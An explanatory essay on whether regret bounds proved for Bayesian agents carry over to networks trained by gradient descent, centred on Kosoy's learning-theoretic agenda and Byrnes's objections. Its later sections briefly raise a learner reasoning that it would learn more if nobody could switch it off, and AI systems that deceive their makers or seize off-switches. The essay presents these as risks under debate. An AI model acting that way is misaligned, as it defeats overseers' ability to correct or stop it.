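# Do regret bounds for ideal Bayesian agents apply to agents trained by gradient descent?

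## What a regret bound promises, and to which learner

A regret bound is a proven upper limit on how much worse a learning algorithm will score than some benchmark. Regret is the benchmark's total score minus the learner's over a stated number of steps, and the bound holds under the theorem's assumptions. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved such bounds for algorithms that predict sequences, choose between medical treatments, or navigate small simulated worlds.

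Many of these proofs concern Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. The AI agents now in use are neural networks trained by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a very large collection of numbers a little at a time and keeps no list of hypotheses. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, disagree about whether theorems about Bayesian agents apply to these networks.

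Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, described in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, centred on performance guarantees. She thinks a good enough theory would let researchers prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least reduce the question to whether the theory's assumptions hold. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes explains that if the score is chosen well, a guarantee of high scores is also a guarantee of safe behaviour. But he doubts that future AI systems will be Bayesian enough for the theorems to apply to them. Kosoy uses the standard textbook definition of regret (her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* refers newcomers to the standard works on bandits and online learning), so we can use the standard theory to judge how useful a bound would be.

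### Ten treatments, 1,024 hypotheses

Suppose a clinic uses a program to learn how well ten treatments for one disease work. The program's designers assume that each treatment is either good, curing 80 percent of patients, or poor, curing 40 percent, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. These combinations form the hypothesis class, the set of environments or predictors that a guarantee refers to.

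The prior is the probability that the program gives to each hypothesis before it sees any patients. Because it has no evidence to favor any hypothesis, it gives each one 1/1,024. The posterior is the prior reweighted by how well each hypothesis predicted the data. Suppose treatment 4 cures its first patient. Hypotheses on which treatment 4 is good gave that outcome a probability of 0.8, and the others gave it 0.4. The hypotheses on which it is good now have twice the total weight of the others, so the probability that treatment 4 is good rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the patient had not recovered, the two probabilities would have been 0.2 and 0.6, and the probability that treatment 4 is good would have dropped to 1/4.

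The clinic's problem is realizable if one of the 1,024 hypotheses is true. This requires that every treatment cure exactly 80 or exactly 40 percent of patients, that patients respond independently, and that nothing change over the years. If one treatment cures 60 percent, or works only in winter, none of the hypotheses is true, so the setting is non-realizable and the learner is misspecified. Agents in the real world are normally misspecified. As Byrnes points out, the true description of the universe includes the computer the agent runs on, and no agent can hold a complete model of something that contains it. Kosoy's own answer is to allow partial models, which are hypotheses that specify some features of the world and leave the rest open.

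### The mixture bound

We first consider the case where the program only forecasts and doctors pick the treatments. Before each outcome, the program assigns a probability to the patient's recovery. Its penalty is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. A forecast of 0.8 incurs a loss of 0.22 if the patient recovers and 1.61 if not.

A Bayesian program forecasts with a mixture, the average of all 1,024 forecasts weighted by the current posterior. Its regret has a limit that takes three lines to prove. Write x for the whole record of outcomes, h(x) for the probability that hypothesis h gives to that record, and w(h) for the prior weight of h. The mixture gives the record the probability

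ξ(x) = Σ w(h) · h(x), summed over all hypotheses.

Each single forecast is a ratio: the mixture's probability for the record including the new outcome, divided by its probability for the record before it. Multiply all the forecasts together and everything cancels except ξ(x), so the program's total log loss is −ln ξ(x). A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, which means ξ(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x) for every h. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

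−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln h(x) + ln(1/w(h)).

The left side is the mixture's loss, and the right side is the loss of hypothesis h plus a constant. The mixture therefore loses at most ln(1/w) more than any hypothesis with prior weight w. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) give the same derivation in an appendix to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*.

For the clinic, the bound is ln(1,024), which is 6.93 nats or 10 bits, one bit for each yes-or-no question about a treatment. A lemma in *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) gives the general rule that regret for a finite class is at most the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. The bound does not grow with the number of patients, so for a million patients it averages about 0.000007 nats each.

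The derivation does not assume that the record was drawn from a probability distribution. The inequality holds for every possible record, including one an adversary chose to make the program perform badly, and it holds whether or not any hypothesis is true. It is therefore a best-in-class guarantee, which bounds regret against the best member of the class.

How useful a regret bound is depends on how well the best hypothesis in the mixture predicts. Suppose all ten treatments cure 60 percent of patients. The closest hypothesis, that all ten are poor, then loses 0.754 nats per patient on average. A forecaster who always predicts 50 percent loses 0.693, and one who knows the true rate loses 0.673. The mixture's total loss is never lower than that of the best hypothesis in hindsight, because the probability it assigns to the data is a weighted average of the probabilities the hypotheses assign,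 which can't exceed the largest of them. After a million patients, the Bayesian program has lost about 61,000 nats more than the forecaster who always predicts 50 percent, even though its regret is still under 7 nats.

Realizability removes this difficulty. If the true distribution is in the class, the benchmark includes it, and a learner that never falls more than 6.93 nats behind it must on average soon stop making large errors. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter proves that the mixture's forecasts then converge to the true probabilities. He also bounds the total loss of decisions based on those forecasts, relative to the loss of a decision-maker who knew the true distribution. In his setting, however, decisions do not affect the sequence being predicted, as an agent's decisions usually would.

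### When the learner has to choose

When the program picks the treatment itself, it observes whether this patient recovered but never what the other nine treatments would have done. Learning theorists call this a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, explain that each decision both gathers information (exploring) and uses existing information (exploiting), and the learner has to balance the two.

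Pure exploitation can leave a learner permanently using the worse option. Suppose treatment A cures 80 percent of patients and treatment B cures 40 percent. A program tries each once, then always uses the one with the better cure rate so far. With probability 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent, A fails on its first patient and B succeeds. A's observed cure rate is then zero, and B's can fall but never reach zero, so the program never tries A again and never gets the data that would correct its error. It loses 0.4 recoveries per patient on average, or about 400,000 over a million patients.

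Algorithms that explore on purpose do far better. Regret here is the number of recoveries lost compared with giving everyone the single best treatment. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) proves that the minimax regret, meaning the expected regret of the best possible algorithm against the worst possible sequence of outcomes, is at most √(2kn) for k treatments and n patients. With ten treatments and a million patients, this is about 4,472 lost recoveries, or under half a percent of the patients. Regret grows more slowly than the number of patients, so the loss per patient shrinks towards zero.

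The same formula is useless for a small clinic. For 100 patients it gives a bound of 44.7, but a program that chose a poor treatment every time, when good ones were available, would lose only 40. A true bound that is too loose to exclude any outcome of interest is called vacuous, and much of the argument over deep learning is about whether the available bounds are vacuous.

No algorithm can improve much on the square root. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, contains a matching lower bound. Suppose nine treatments cure half their patients and the tenth is better by √(k/n), which for the large clinic is about 0.3 percentage points. Detecting a gap that small takes roughly as many trials as there are patients, so every algorithm loses on the order of √(kn) cures, here about 3,162, before it can identify the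 better treatment.

### Good on average over a prior

The bandit bounds so far hold in every environment of the stated type. For many problems, researchers prove a weaker result, a bound on Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over environments drawn from a prior. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that a worst-case bound is also a Bayesian bound, since an average cannot exceed the worst case. Bayesian bounds also generally assume that the algorithm knows the prior.

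The usual algorithm in these proofs is posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling. The program draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, updates the posterior on the result, and draws again. It explores because it sometimes draws unlikely hypotheses. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, show that its Bayesian regret is at most 14√(nk) under any prior, and that for some prior no algorithm can achieve less than √(nk)/20. For the large clinic, the upper bound is about 44,000 and the lower bound about 158.

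A well-informed prior lowers the limit. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) bounds expected regret by √(H·d·T/2), where T is the number of steps, d is the dimension of the problem (ten, for ten separate treatments), and H is the entropy of the prior over which action is best, a measure of uncertainty. If each treatment is equally likely to be the best one, the large clinic's limit is about 3,390. If the prior puts 99 percent on a single treatment and spreads the rest evenly, the limit falls to about 620. This lower figure is an average over clinics drawn from the confident prior, so it guarantees little for the one clinic in a hundred where a different treatment is best.

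Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, carry the method over to environments with states, where an action also changes what the agent faces next. Their bound on Bayesian regret is of order τS√(AT log(SAT)), for episodes of τ steps, S states, A actions and T steps in all. Each episode starts afresh, so no mistake is permanent. (Most such theorems exclude traps, states from which no later action can recover near-optimal reward.)

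They also ran the algorithm on RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which the agent must keep swimming against a current to reach a large reward. It lost about 69 units of reward over 10,000 steps, against 1,260 for a rival algorithm with a similar bound. With the constants from the proof, the bound for 10,000 steps is roughly 318,000, but no algorithm could lose more than 10,000, because the reward is at most 1 per step. The bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 16 million steps. A learner can therefore do very well while its bound is vacuous, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that a learner is bad, and it doesn't explain why a learner does well.

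### From the average to one environment

An agent is deployed into one environment, and an average over many is of interest only for what it implies about that one. The implication is easy to derive. Let R be the Bayesian regret and R(h) the expected regret in environment h. By definition R = Σ w(h) · R(h). If the benchmark is the best possible policy for each environment, no R(h) can be negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term: R ≥ w(h) · R(h). Dividing,

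R(h) ≤ R / w(h).

Osband and colleagues use this inequality to show that, as time goes to infinity, their guarantee holds for any family of environments with non-zero prior weight. The guarantee is much weaker at finite times. Suppose we have proved only that a program's Bayesian regret is 4,472 over a million patients. For a clinic with a prior weight of 1/1,024, the limit is then 4.6 million lost recoveries, which is more than the number of patients. For a clinic with a prior weight of one in a million, it is 4.5 billion. If regret keeps growing with the square root of time, the limit for this second clinic falls below the worst possible loss (0.4 per patient) only after about 125 trillion patients.

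In forecasting, the same one-in-a-million weight adds only ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, to the regret bound. Both derivations keep one term of a sum and drop the rest, but the logarithm in the forecasting loss turns division by the weight w into a small added constant. Regret measured in recoveries has no logarithm, so the division by w remains.

For plain bandits, R/w is a loose bound, because the worst-case bounds apply there and are far tighter. In general, though, a program can have low Bayesian regret and still do very badly in an environment with little weight. Suppose it does well everywhere except in one environment of weight one in a million, where it loses all 400,000 recoveries that it could lose. That loss adds only 0.4 of a recovery to its Bayesian regret, so someone who looked only at the average would not notice it.

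We should also expect the weights to be small. A common way to build Occam's razor into a prior is to halve a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. A twenty-bit hypothesis then gets a weight of about one in a million, and any useful description of a real workplace or computer network would take far more than twenty bits. Kosoy makes the general point in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a Bayes-optimal algorithm does well on average across an ensemble of possible universes, but we observe only one, and without a stronger guarantee it is unclear why the algorithm should do well in ours. She therefore asks for what statisticians call frequentist guarantees, which hold in each environment of the class separately.

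### What gradient descent does

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, trains a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. (These are unrelated to the prior weights above.) The weights start at random values. The computer runs the network on a random batch of data and measures the loss. It then uses calculus to work out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new batches a very large number of times. The result is one setting of the weights. The procedure never writes down a prior, enumerates hypotheses or computes a posterior.

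Engineers often train agents with policy gradient methods, which adjust the weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Foster and Rakhlin call these methods the workhorse of deep reinforcement learning but leave them out of their monograph. They explain that the existing guarantees require data that already cover the relevant states, and that little is known about how such methods explore outside small or linear problems. The bandit theorems of the previous pages are therefore about other algorithms, and applying them to a network requires a further argument.

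### Two learners in one system

We must first specify which learner that argument concerns, because a modern agent involves two. Suppose engineers simulate a million clinics, each drawn from the 1,024 hypotheses, and use SGD to train one network to choose treatments in all of them. The process that changes the weights is the training-time learner. The engineers then freeze the weights and install the network in a real clinic, where it still adapts. If treatment 4 fails three patients in a row, those failures become part of the network's input, and it may switch to treatment 7 even though its weights haven't changed. The in-context learner is the network in this role, with fixed weights and a growing record of the current episode.

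Genewein and colleagues study a forecasting version of this arrangement. Their training loop samples a task, generates a sequence of data from it, takes one or more optimization steps on the network's log loss over that sequence, and starts again. Data produced in this way come, in effect, from a Bayesian mixture whose prior is the engineers' own distribution over tasks, and that mixture is the unique predictor with the lowest expected loss. SGD thus pushes the network towards behaving like a Bayesian within each sequence, even if SGD itself is nothing of the kind. The network gets there only if some setting of its weights can represent the mixture and if training finds that setting. (The paper uses "realizability" for the former condition, which is not the sense of the word here.)

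Regret means different things for the two learners. For the training-time learner, a step is an update to the weights, and the natural benchmark is the best fixed setting of the weights. For the in-context learner, a step is a prediction or an action within one episode, and the benchmark is the best policy for that episode's environment. A network that took a billion simulated patients to train may need only fifty patients to learn which treatment works best at a new clinic. Training can also converge quickly on a network that ignores its record and gives everyone treatment 2.

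*When Greedy Wins* (2025) used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train language models on 50-step bandit games, then measured their regret on 300-step games. The trained models did better than the original ones and were comparable to classical bandit algorithms, including Thompson sampling. These regret figures are for the trained models learning in context, not for the training process that changed their weights. They are also measurements on the games tested, whereas a bound would cover untested games too. Some of the models became more erratic in their worst cases when the type of game changed.

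### Three ways a bound could carry over

Training may approximate Bayesian inference. If the network that SGD returns resembles a random draw from a posterior over networks, theorems about posteriors would apply, at least roughly, to the training-time learner. The guarantee would be weaker, because the mixture bound applies to an average over all hypotheses, and a single draw does worse than that average in expectation. We would also need to identify the prior, because every limit in the Bayesian theory depends on it.

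Another approach is to prove a bound for gradient training directly, without Bayes. The hypothesis class would then be the set of functions that a network of a given shape can learn, and the proof would track the weights step by step. This bound would also concern the training-time learner. However, the theorem may need networks so wide, or so much data, that its bound rules out nothing about the systems in use.

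The remaining route goes through the in-context learner. Perhaps SGD is not Bayesian in any useful sense but produces networks that learn in a Bayesian way within their context, as the training loop of Genewein and colleagues gives reason to hope. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) credits Park and colleagues with perhaps the first direct study, in 2025, of whether a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can be a no-regret agent, one whose average regret per step goes to zero. Of the three routes, this one applies most directly to a deployed agent whose weights are frozen. However, the agent's prior would be the distribution of its training tasks, so an environment that was rare in training would have a small prior weight w and therefore a weak regret bound.

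## The argument that deep learning must satisfy a learning guarantee

Kosoy's case for a bound does not depend on which of these three routes works. She starts from the success of the learners we already have and reasons back to a theorem that nobody has found yet:

1. Powerful learners exist. Human brains are one kind, and deep networks (neural networks with many layers) are another.
2. No algorithm can learn everything.
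3. Each powerful learner must therefore have some class of problems that it learns well.
4. Brains and deep networks do well on so many kinds of problem that the class probably has a simple mathematical description.
5. So these learners satisfy a regret bound on that class, although we do not yet know the class or how quickly the regret shrinks.

Kosoy offered this argument to Byrnes, who had told her that human-level algorithms with strong guarantees might not exist. In a comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she states the conclusion more strongly. She writes that any reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns from the rewards its actions bring) must have vanishing Bayesian regret relative to some natural prior to deserve being called reasonable. She thinks deep reinforcement learning also meets this condition, but that researchers can't yet describe the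 right prior and the convergence rate. One of her leads is a theorem by Allen-Zhu and colleagues about three-layer networks.

"Vanishing" refers to a limit. An agent of this kind multiplies the value of a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent of its full value, and with γ = 0.999 it counts for 90 percent. As γ approaches 1, the agent plans over longer and longer periods, and its regret vanishes if the average loss per step over such a period shrinks to zero. The claim doesn't include an estimate of how long the period must be before the loss is small.

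### Problems that defeat every learner

The premise that no algorithm learns everything has a short proof. Suppose a program must predict 20 yes-or-no outcomes, one at a time. At each step, half of the possible sequences that match the outcomes so far continue with yes and half with no, so either prediction is right in exactly half of them. Every program therefore gets an average of 10 predictions right over all 2²⁰ possible sequences. A program that gets 18 right on sequences with some pattern must average fewer than 10 on the rest.

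When an agent has to act, two environments can be enough to rule out vanishing regret on all of them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a choice between two actions, each of which leads to a state that the agent can never leave. Action A leads to the better state in one environment, and action B does in the other. The agent can't find out which environment it is in before it chooses, so in at least one of them it has at least a 1/2 probability of ending up in the worse state, where it loses reward at every later step. No learner has vanishing regret on both environments, so any prior for which Kosoy's claim holds must give at least one of them no weight. Since real life includes irreversible choices, this substantially restricts what "natural" can mean.

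In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy cites another limit, this one computational. Theorists have shown that a network can fail to learn a perfect pattern in the data even when some setting of its weights would express that pattern exactly. In general, neither gradient descent nor any other practical algorithm will find that setting, because the search takes too long.

Yet gradient descent often does find good settings for text, sound and images. Kosoy infers that real data have some property that makes them learnable, and that this property must be general because such different kinds of data share it. She speculates that it has to do with compositionality. We can often describe the world as parts, or as processes at different scales of space and time, and work out each one more or less separately. On this account, the hypothesis class for a deep network contains only the functions that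 gradient descent can reach from data, which is a smaller set than the functions the network can represent. Theorists can describe part of this class for networks of two or three layers, or under other simplifying assumptions, but she told Petillo that they were not close to a full answer.

### Why Kosoy leaves deep learning theory to others

Kosoy has a candidate for the natural prior, or at least a list of requirements for one. She calls it the frugal universal prior. It should give more probability to hypotheses that are simpler to describe and be rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world. A computer should be able to find a near-optimal policy for each hypothesis in a reasonable time. If there are no traps, some practical algorithm should also be able to learn the whole class of hypotheses with a good regret bound. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls it plausible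 that transformers are already learning algorithms for such a prior.

The suggestion that transformers learn this prior well isn't independent evidence that a regret bound exists, because a good bound is one of the requirements and so is already assumed. The evidence has to come from how broadly the networks succeed.

If transformers do learn the frugal prior, a theory of deep learning would be a direct way to discover what that prior is. Kosoy lists such a theory among her research directions but doesn't make it a priority, because mainstream academics already give the subject a lot of attention and because a breakthrough might help companies build more capable AI, which she considers dangerous while alignment remains unsolved. She advises alignment researchers who work on it to be ready to keep some results private.

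In her interview with Petillo, she gives reasons of a different kind. The first human-level AI may not use today's algorithms. She also wants her theory to apply to humans, so that it can describe how an AI would learn a person's values. And she thinks a question such as what it means for a system to be aligned needs a more general theory than one about a single family of algorithms.

She hopes somebody will explain deep learning, so that researchers can combine the explanation with her theory of agents and prove things about real systems. If nobody does, she thinks engineers might still use her theory to build new algorithms with guarantees, or as an analogy when designing systems it doesn't cover. For example, Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network.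 The mathematics of the table guided the design of the network version, even though the theorems about the table don't cover it. Such an analogy can suggest a good design, but it gives no bound on the regret of the deployed system.

### Every algorithm does well somewhere

Any algorithm, however bad, has a class of problems it learns well. For example, a program for the clinic that gives every patient treatment 4 and ignores the results has zero regret on the 512 hypotheses in which treatment 4 is good, and on the one in which all ten treatments are poor. Its Bayesian regret is therefore zero under a prior that spreads its weight evenly over these 513 hypotheses. The class also has a short description, as the set of hypotheses in which either treatment 4 is good or no treatment is.

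Kosoy is aware of this problem and has remarked that a class with only one environment is trivially learnable, by the policy that is best for that environment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes a similar point about goals. Any policy is Bayes-optimal under every prior if we credit it with a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. Her claim about reinforcement learning therefore depends mostly on what "natural" means. If it only means that the prior has a short description, then the program that always chooses treatment 4 qualifies.

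The claim has content only if we can specify the class of environments without mentioning the algorithm, so that we can decide whether an environment belongs before running the learner on it. The class should also be wide enough to include the environments we care about. The priors for which theorists have efficient learning algorithms are much too narrow. The best-studied ones cover environments with a small number of states, or with many states but a simple linear structure. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, such priors require every action to be reversible, usually lack anything like Occam's razor, and are too poor to capture a sophisticated model of the real world.

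Broad success could still be evidence for a simple description, and we can estimate how strong that evidence would be. Suppose researchers try a network on 100 tasks and record which ones it learns. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records. Suppose they then find a 50-bit rule that correctly separates the tasks the network learned from the ones it didn't. There are at most 2⁵⁰ rules of that length, so if every record were equally likely, the chance that at least one of them would fit is at most 2⁵⁰/2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. A rule that short which fit all 100 results would almost certainly reflect a real pattern in what the network learns, and we could rely on it for new tasks.

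Nobody has such a rule for deep networks. We have a long and varied list of successes, but researchers picked those tasks partly because they expected networks to do well on them. The failures matter as much as the successes, because the rule "networks learn everything" fits every success, and we know that rule is false. So I would treat the simple description as a reasonable conjecture with some evidence behind it. We can't yet tell from the argument which environments the bound would cover, and an engineer would need to know that for a particular deployment.

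### A password of twenty bits

Even if the conjecture is right and the natural prior is some kind of simplicity prior, a second difficulty is that environments with short descriptions can take a very long time to learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* illustrates this with a password game.

In one example game, the password is 20 binary digits long and the agent types one digit per step. If its 20 digits match the password, it enters a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it stays there. If they don't match, it returns to the start without a reward. The game has no traps, because the agent can always try again.

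An agent that knows the password reaches the reward in 20 steps. An agent that doesn't know it has to try the 1,048,576 possibilities one by one, since each failed attempt rules out only one password. This takes about 524,000 attempts on average and about a million at worst. At 20 steps per attempt, the agent's average regret is around 10.5 million.

But the game is simple by the usual measures. Its description consists of the rules, which are the same for every password, and 20 digits. Its diameter, which is the longest time that an informed agent needs to get from one state to another, is only 39 steps. (If the agent has typed a wrong first digit, it must type 19 more to get back to the start, and then the 20 correct ones.)

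In the password example, the agent's expected regret over 10 million steps is about 7.6 million, because it still has a slightly better than even chance of not having found the password. Kosoy notes that one might naively expect regret to grow as some power of the description length, times some power of the diameter, times a power of the number of steps that is less than one. Russo and Van Roy's result for bandits, where regret grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, makes this look reasonable. But if the bound were √(K·D·T), with K = 200 bits for the rules and password together, D = 39 for the diameter, and T = 10 million steps, regret could be no more than about 280,000.

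Changing the exponents doesn't fix the formula, because ten more digits add 10 bits to the description and 20 steps to the diameter but multiply the search by 1,024. For a long enough password, any formula of this type gives a limit that is too low.

Forecasting does not have this problem. If somebody else types the password and a Bayesian program predicts each digit, the mixture bound limits the program's total loss to 20 bits. An agent, by contrast, must type the whole password itself before it sees the reward.

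The password game is a problem for the bound rather than for deep networks in particular, since no learner could find the password any faster. A simplicity prior gives some weight to password games because their descriptions are short. If a bound holds separately for every environment in the class, with a limit set by description length, it must be loose enough to allow for the environments that are slowest to learn. It is then too loose to be of much use for environments of the same length that are easy to learn.

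Theorists can avoid the problem by assuming that it doesn't arise. Ronca and De Giacomo, whose work Kosoy discusses, assume that an agent acting at random has a high probability of reaching every state. An agent that enters twenty random digits reaches the password state about once in a million attempts, so the assumption excludes the password game. Kosoy thinks it also excludes too many other environments.

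Her own proposal begins with an oddity in the definition of Bayesian regret, which can change with how we describe the same game. We can describe the password game as 1,048,576 hypotheses, each with a fixed password, or as a single hypothesis in which the environment draws the password at random before the game begins. An agent that tries every password in turn behaves the same way and earns the same average reward under both descriptions. However, its Bayesian regret is 10.5 million under the first description and zero under the second, because the benchmark in the second is the best that anyone could do without knowing the result of the draw.

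This makes the triviality problem worse, because anyone can give a Bayes-optimal agent zero regret by merging the whole prior into one hypothesis. We need a principled way to decide which facts the agent should learn and which are luck. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests a measure called sophistication. An environment can be written as a program plus an input, and its sophistication is the length of the shortest program that keeps their combined length close to the minimum. This measures how much structure there is to learn. The input holds the remaining information, which is random and which the agent can only get by brute force. In the password game, the rules go into the program and the 20 digits go into the input.

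Kosoy hopes for a regret bound that counts the two amounts separately, so that having many arbitrary keys and serial numbers in an environment does not weaken the guarantee for learning its rules. She proposed this as a research direction in 2023, without a theorem. If it works, the bound would guarantee how quickly an agent learns the structure of its environment, but an agent could satisfy it and still spend years locked out by a password.

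### One core or many tricks

The inference from broad success to a simple description also depends on what general intelligence is like. In an online discussion of her agenda, Kosoy distinguished two views. On View A, a simple mathematical algorithm can solve any problem in some very broad natural domain. On View B, intelligence is a large collection of unrelated algorithms, each tailored to its own problem and produced only by fairly crude trial and error.

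She thinks human history is evidence for View A. Evolution shaped our brains by trial and error on a limited set of problems, such as gathering berries and escaping lions. If View B is right, this should have produced brains that solve those problems and almost no others. If View A is right, the general algorithm is simple, so trial and error has a reasonable chance of finding it, and a brain that contains it can also solve problems its ancestors never met. Humans have landed on the moon, which should surprise someone who holds View B but not someone who holds View A.

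One objection was that the brain looks exactly like an enormous kludge of heuristics, so its success should count in favour of kludges. Kosoy agreed that trial and error produced the brain but said this doesn't settle what is inside it. The brain may have a simple core that is inefficient and buggy, surrounded by a lot of legacy code.

Another participant preferred a view between the two, in which intelligence is perhaps a large number of innovations that each help a little over a fairly broad range of tasks. The commenter suggested that the human body is like this, with no simple core that explains how we handle objects but many features that help with many different jobs. Kosoy answered that the body does have a simple core, made up of a spine, jointed arms and legs, and fingers. She said this core is probably enough to do, in some way, nearly everything that people can do with their hands,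 and the remaining details make it more efficient. She found the intermediate view plausible, but she expected that a small number of innovations would also account for intelligence if we ignore polynomial factors in running time and logarithmic factors in regret.

The moon landing is strong evidence against View B, but it doesn't help much in choosing between View A and the intermediate view, which also predicts that abilities evolved for one set of tasks will be useful for others. The factors that Kosoy is willing to ignore often decide whether a bound is useful or, like the one for posterior sampling on RiverSwim, vacuous. If a simple core explains only the general form of a bound, and the constants depend on thousands of small innovations, the theorem could be elegant but vacuous for any period we care about.

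Humans may also succeed for a reason that involves no guarantee over a class of environments. One critic in the same discussion pointed out that evolution tries out many priors and might have kept one that suits our world, in which case humans could do well here but not in most other worlds. Kosoy replied that agents with simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds because of what she calls Bayesian paranoia. An agent that thinks it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell never lifts the arm, so it never learns that lifting it is harmless. This is another reason why she wants a guarantee for each environment separately. The critic conceded that we still need to explain why any simple prior should suit our universe. That is a weaker conclusion than Kosoy's, since a prior can suit one universe even if no bound holds for a whole class of them.

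Kosoy has said she is more confident that a mathematical theory of intelligence is possible than that strong AI can rest on simple mathematical principles. Her programme needs the theory, and she expects the theory to settle whether there is a simple algorithm. The argument about deep learning also requires that the class of problems networks learn is simple.

### Inventing concepts

Byrnes has trouble seeing how strong learning guarantees could extend to a system that can do what human scientists do. The algorithms he associates with such guarantees are bandit algorithms. A system that does science must discover new concepts, and nobody knows in advance what those concepts will look like, how many there are, how hard they will be to find, or how well they will generalize.

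Kosoy replied that a mathematician can prove a theorem about every x without imagining every x. She added that the programmers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could not have anticipated the strategies it discovered. This answers the worry about foresight well, but the theorem still has to state which x it covers, and AlphaGo, as Byrnes pointed out, has no performance guarantee. Its success shows that a program can find ideas its makers did not have, but not whether anyone can prove how well such a program will do.

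Kosoy argued that the lack of a guarantee today is no evidence that none exists, because research aims to find things we don't yet have. She granted that a theorem about the brain would be very hard to prove, because the brain may not cleanly implement any particular algorithm. The same might be true of a trained network. If so, brains and networks could show that good learning is possible, but the theorems might apply only to cleaner algorithms that nobody uses.

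Byrnes explains how he thinks concept discovery works by imagining an AI in a world where nobody has invented the concept of informational entropy. The AI might never find the concept, and its predictions would be worse. It might start with a prior that includes every possible way of thinking about the world, and eliminate the wrong ones as data come in. Or it might notice an odd pattern, decide to look into it, try a few ideas and eventually invent the concept. Byrnes thinks that only this last process can reach human level in practice.

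Kosoy objected that he was confusing an algorithm with a requirement. A powerful learner must be able to learn a very rich set of hypotheses, but it could do this by adding detail gradually instead of storing them all and ruling them out one by one. The same misunderstanding comes up in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, where Byrnes remarks that deep Q-learning does not look at all Bayesian. Kosoy answers that she makes no strong claims about what algorithms do internally, and that a Bayesian regret bound is a standard that any kind of algorithm might meet. She says that ordinary Q-learning meets it, but that we can prove very little about deep Q-learning.

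Byrnes accepts that learners could add detail gradually, but argues that the best ways of doing so would be dangerous. He compares understanding a new field to winning a video game. In both, the tree of possible moves is huge, good moves are often recognizable only in hindsight, and the reliable way to improve is to try things and remember what worked. So he expects a human-level AI to use reinforcement learning on its own thoughts, with rewards for ideas that turn out to be useful. To help someone who designs microscopes, for example, it should be able to suspect that a branch of mathematics is relevant to lenses, make studying it a temporary goal, and reread a textbook because it expects this to help. He argues that a system that can do this could also work out that it would learn more if nobody could switch it off.

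Kosoy agreed that human-level learning involves something like this. She said she was trying to formalize it with a model she then called Turing RL and later renamed metacognitive agents. In this model, an agent can act on the outside world and can also run programs and observe their outputs. It learns from experience which computations are worth running, and it can use what it learns to improve its own learning.

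Because an agent has to experiment in order to learn, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes in its model that running most programs causes no irreversible harm in the outside world. This is surely right for a program that adds up a column of numbers. But the assumption is central to their disagreement because Byrnes fears thinking that leads to plans, and it excludes most of the cases he has in mind.

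### Would the proof need a lemma about alignment?

Byrnes and Kosoy also disagree about what a proof would look like, if there is one. Existing proofs of regret bounds are ordinary learning theory and never mention AI systems that deceive their makers or seize their off-switches. Kosoy expects that proofs about more capable learners can keep this form. Byrnes expects them to change, because an algorithm that pursues its own goals will probably score badly on the official objective unless those goals match it, and a proof that the algorithm scores well would have to show that they match. He imagined a long subsection headed "Lemma 1: This learning algorithm will be aligned". Anyone who could prove that lemma would already have solved the alignment problem, so the regret bound would add little.

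Kosoy compared her approach to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure covers attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as the proof's mathematical assumptions hold. The reasoning also seemed circular to her, because she did not see what the lemma could be other than a performance guarantee.

Byrnes answered by defining alignment for a learner that builds a model of the world, marks some things in the model as goals, and makes plans to bring them about. Such a learner is aligned if the marked things correspond to maximizing its official objective, and if this stays true as the model improves. Unlike a regret bound, which concerns only what the learner does, this definition concerns what is inside it. He allowed that the two might be mathematically equivalent, but he still expected any proof to start with the goals and derive the performance from them. In his view, alignment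 is hard and a learner will be aligned only if its designers build in specific features for the purpose, so a proof would have to show that those features work.

This is a forecast about a proof nobody has written, so neither of them could settle it. I think Byrnes is right that a theorem about all learners of a certain kind must fail if some of them pursue the wrong goals and score badly as a result. The theorem would need an assumption that excludes those learners, but it doesn't follow that the assumption has to mention goals. For example, posterior sampling also makes plans, and its regret bound depends on how it draws hypotheses and updates on the results.

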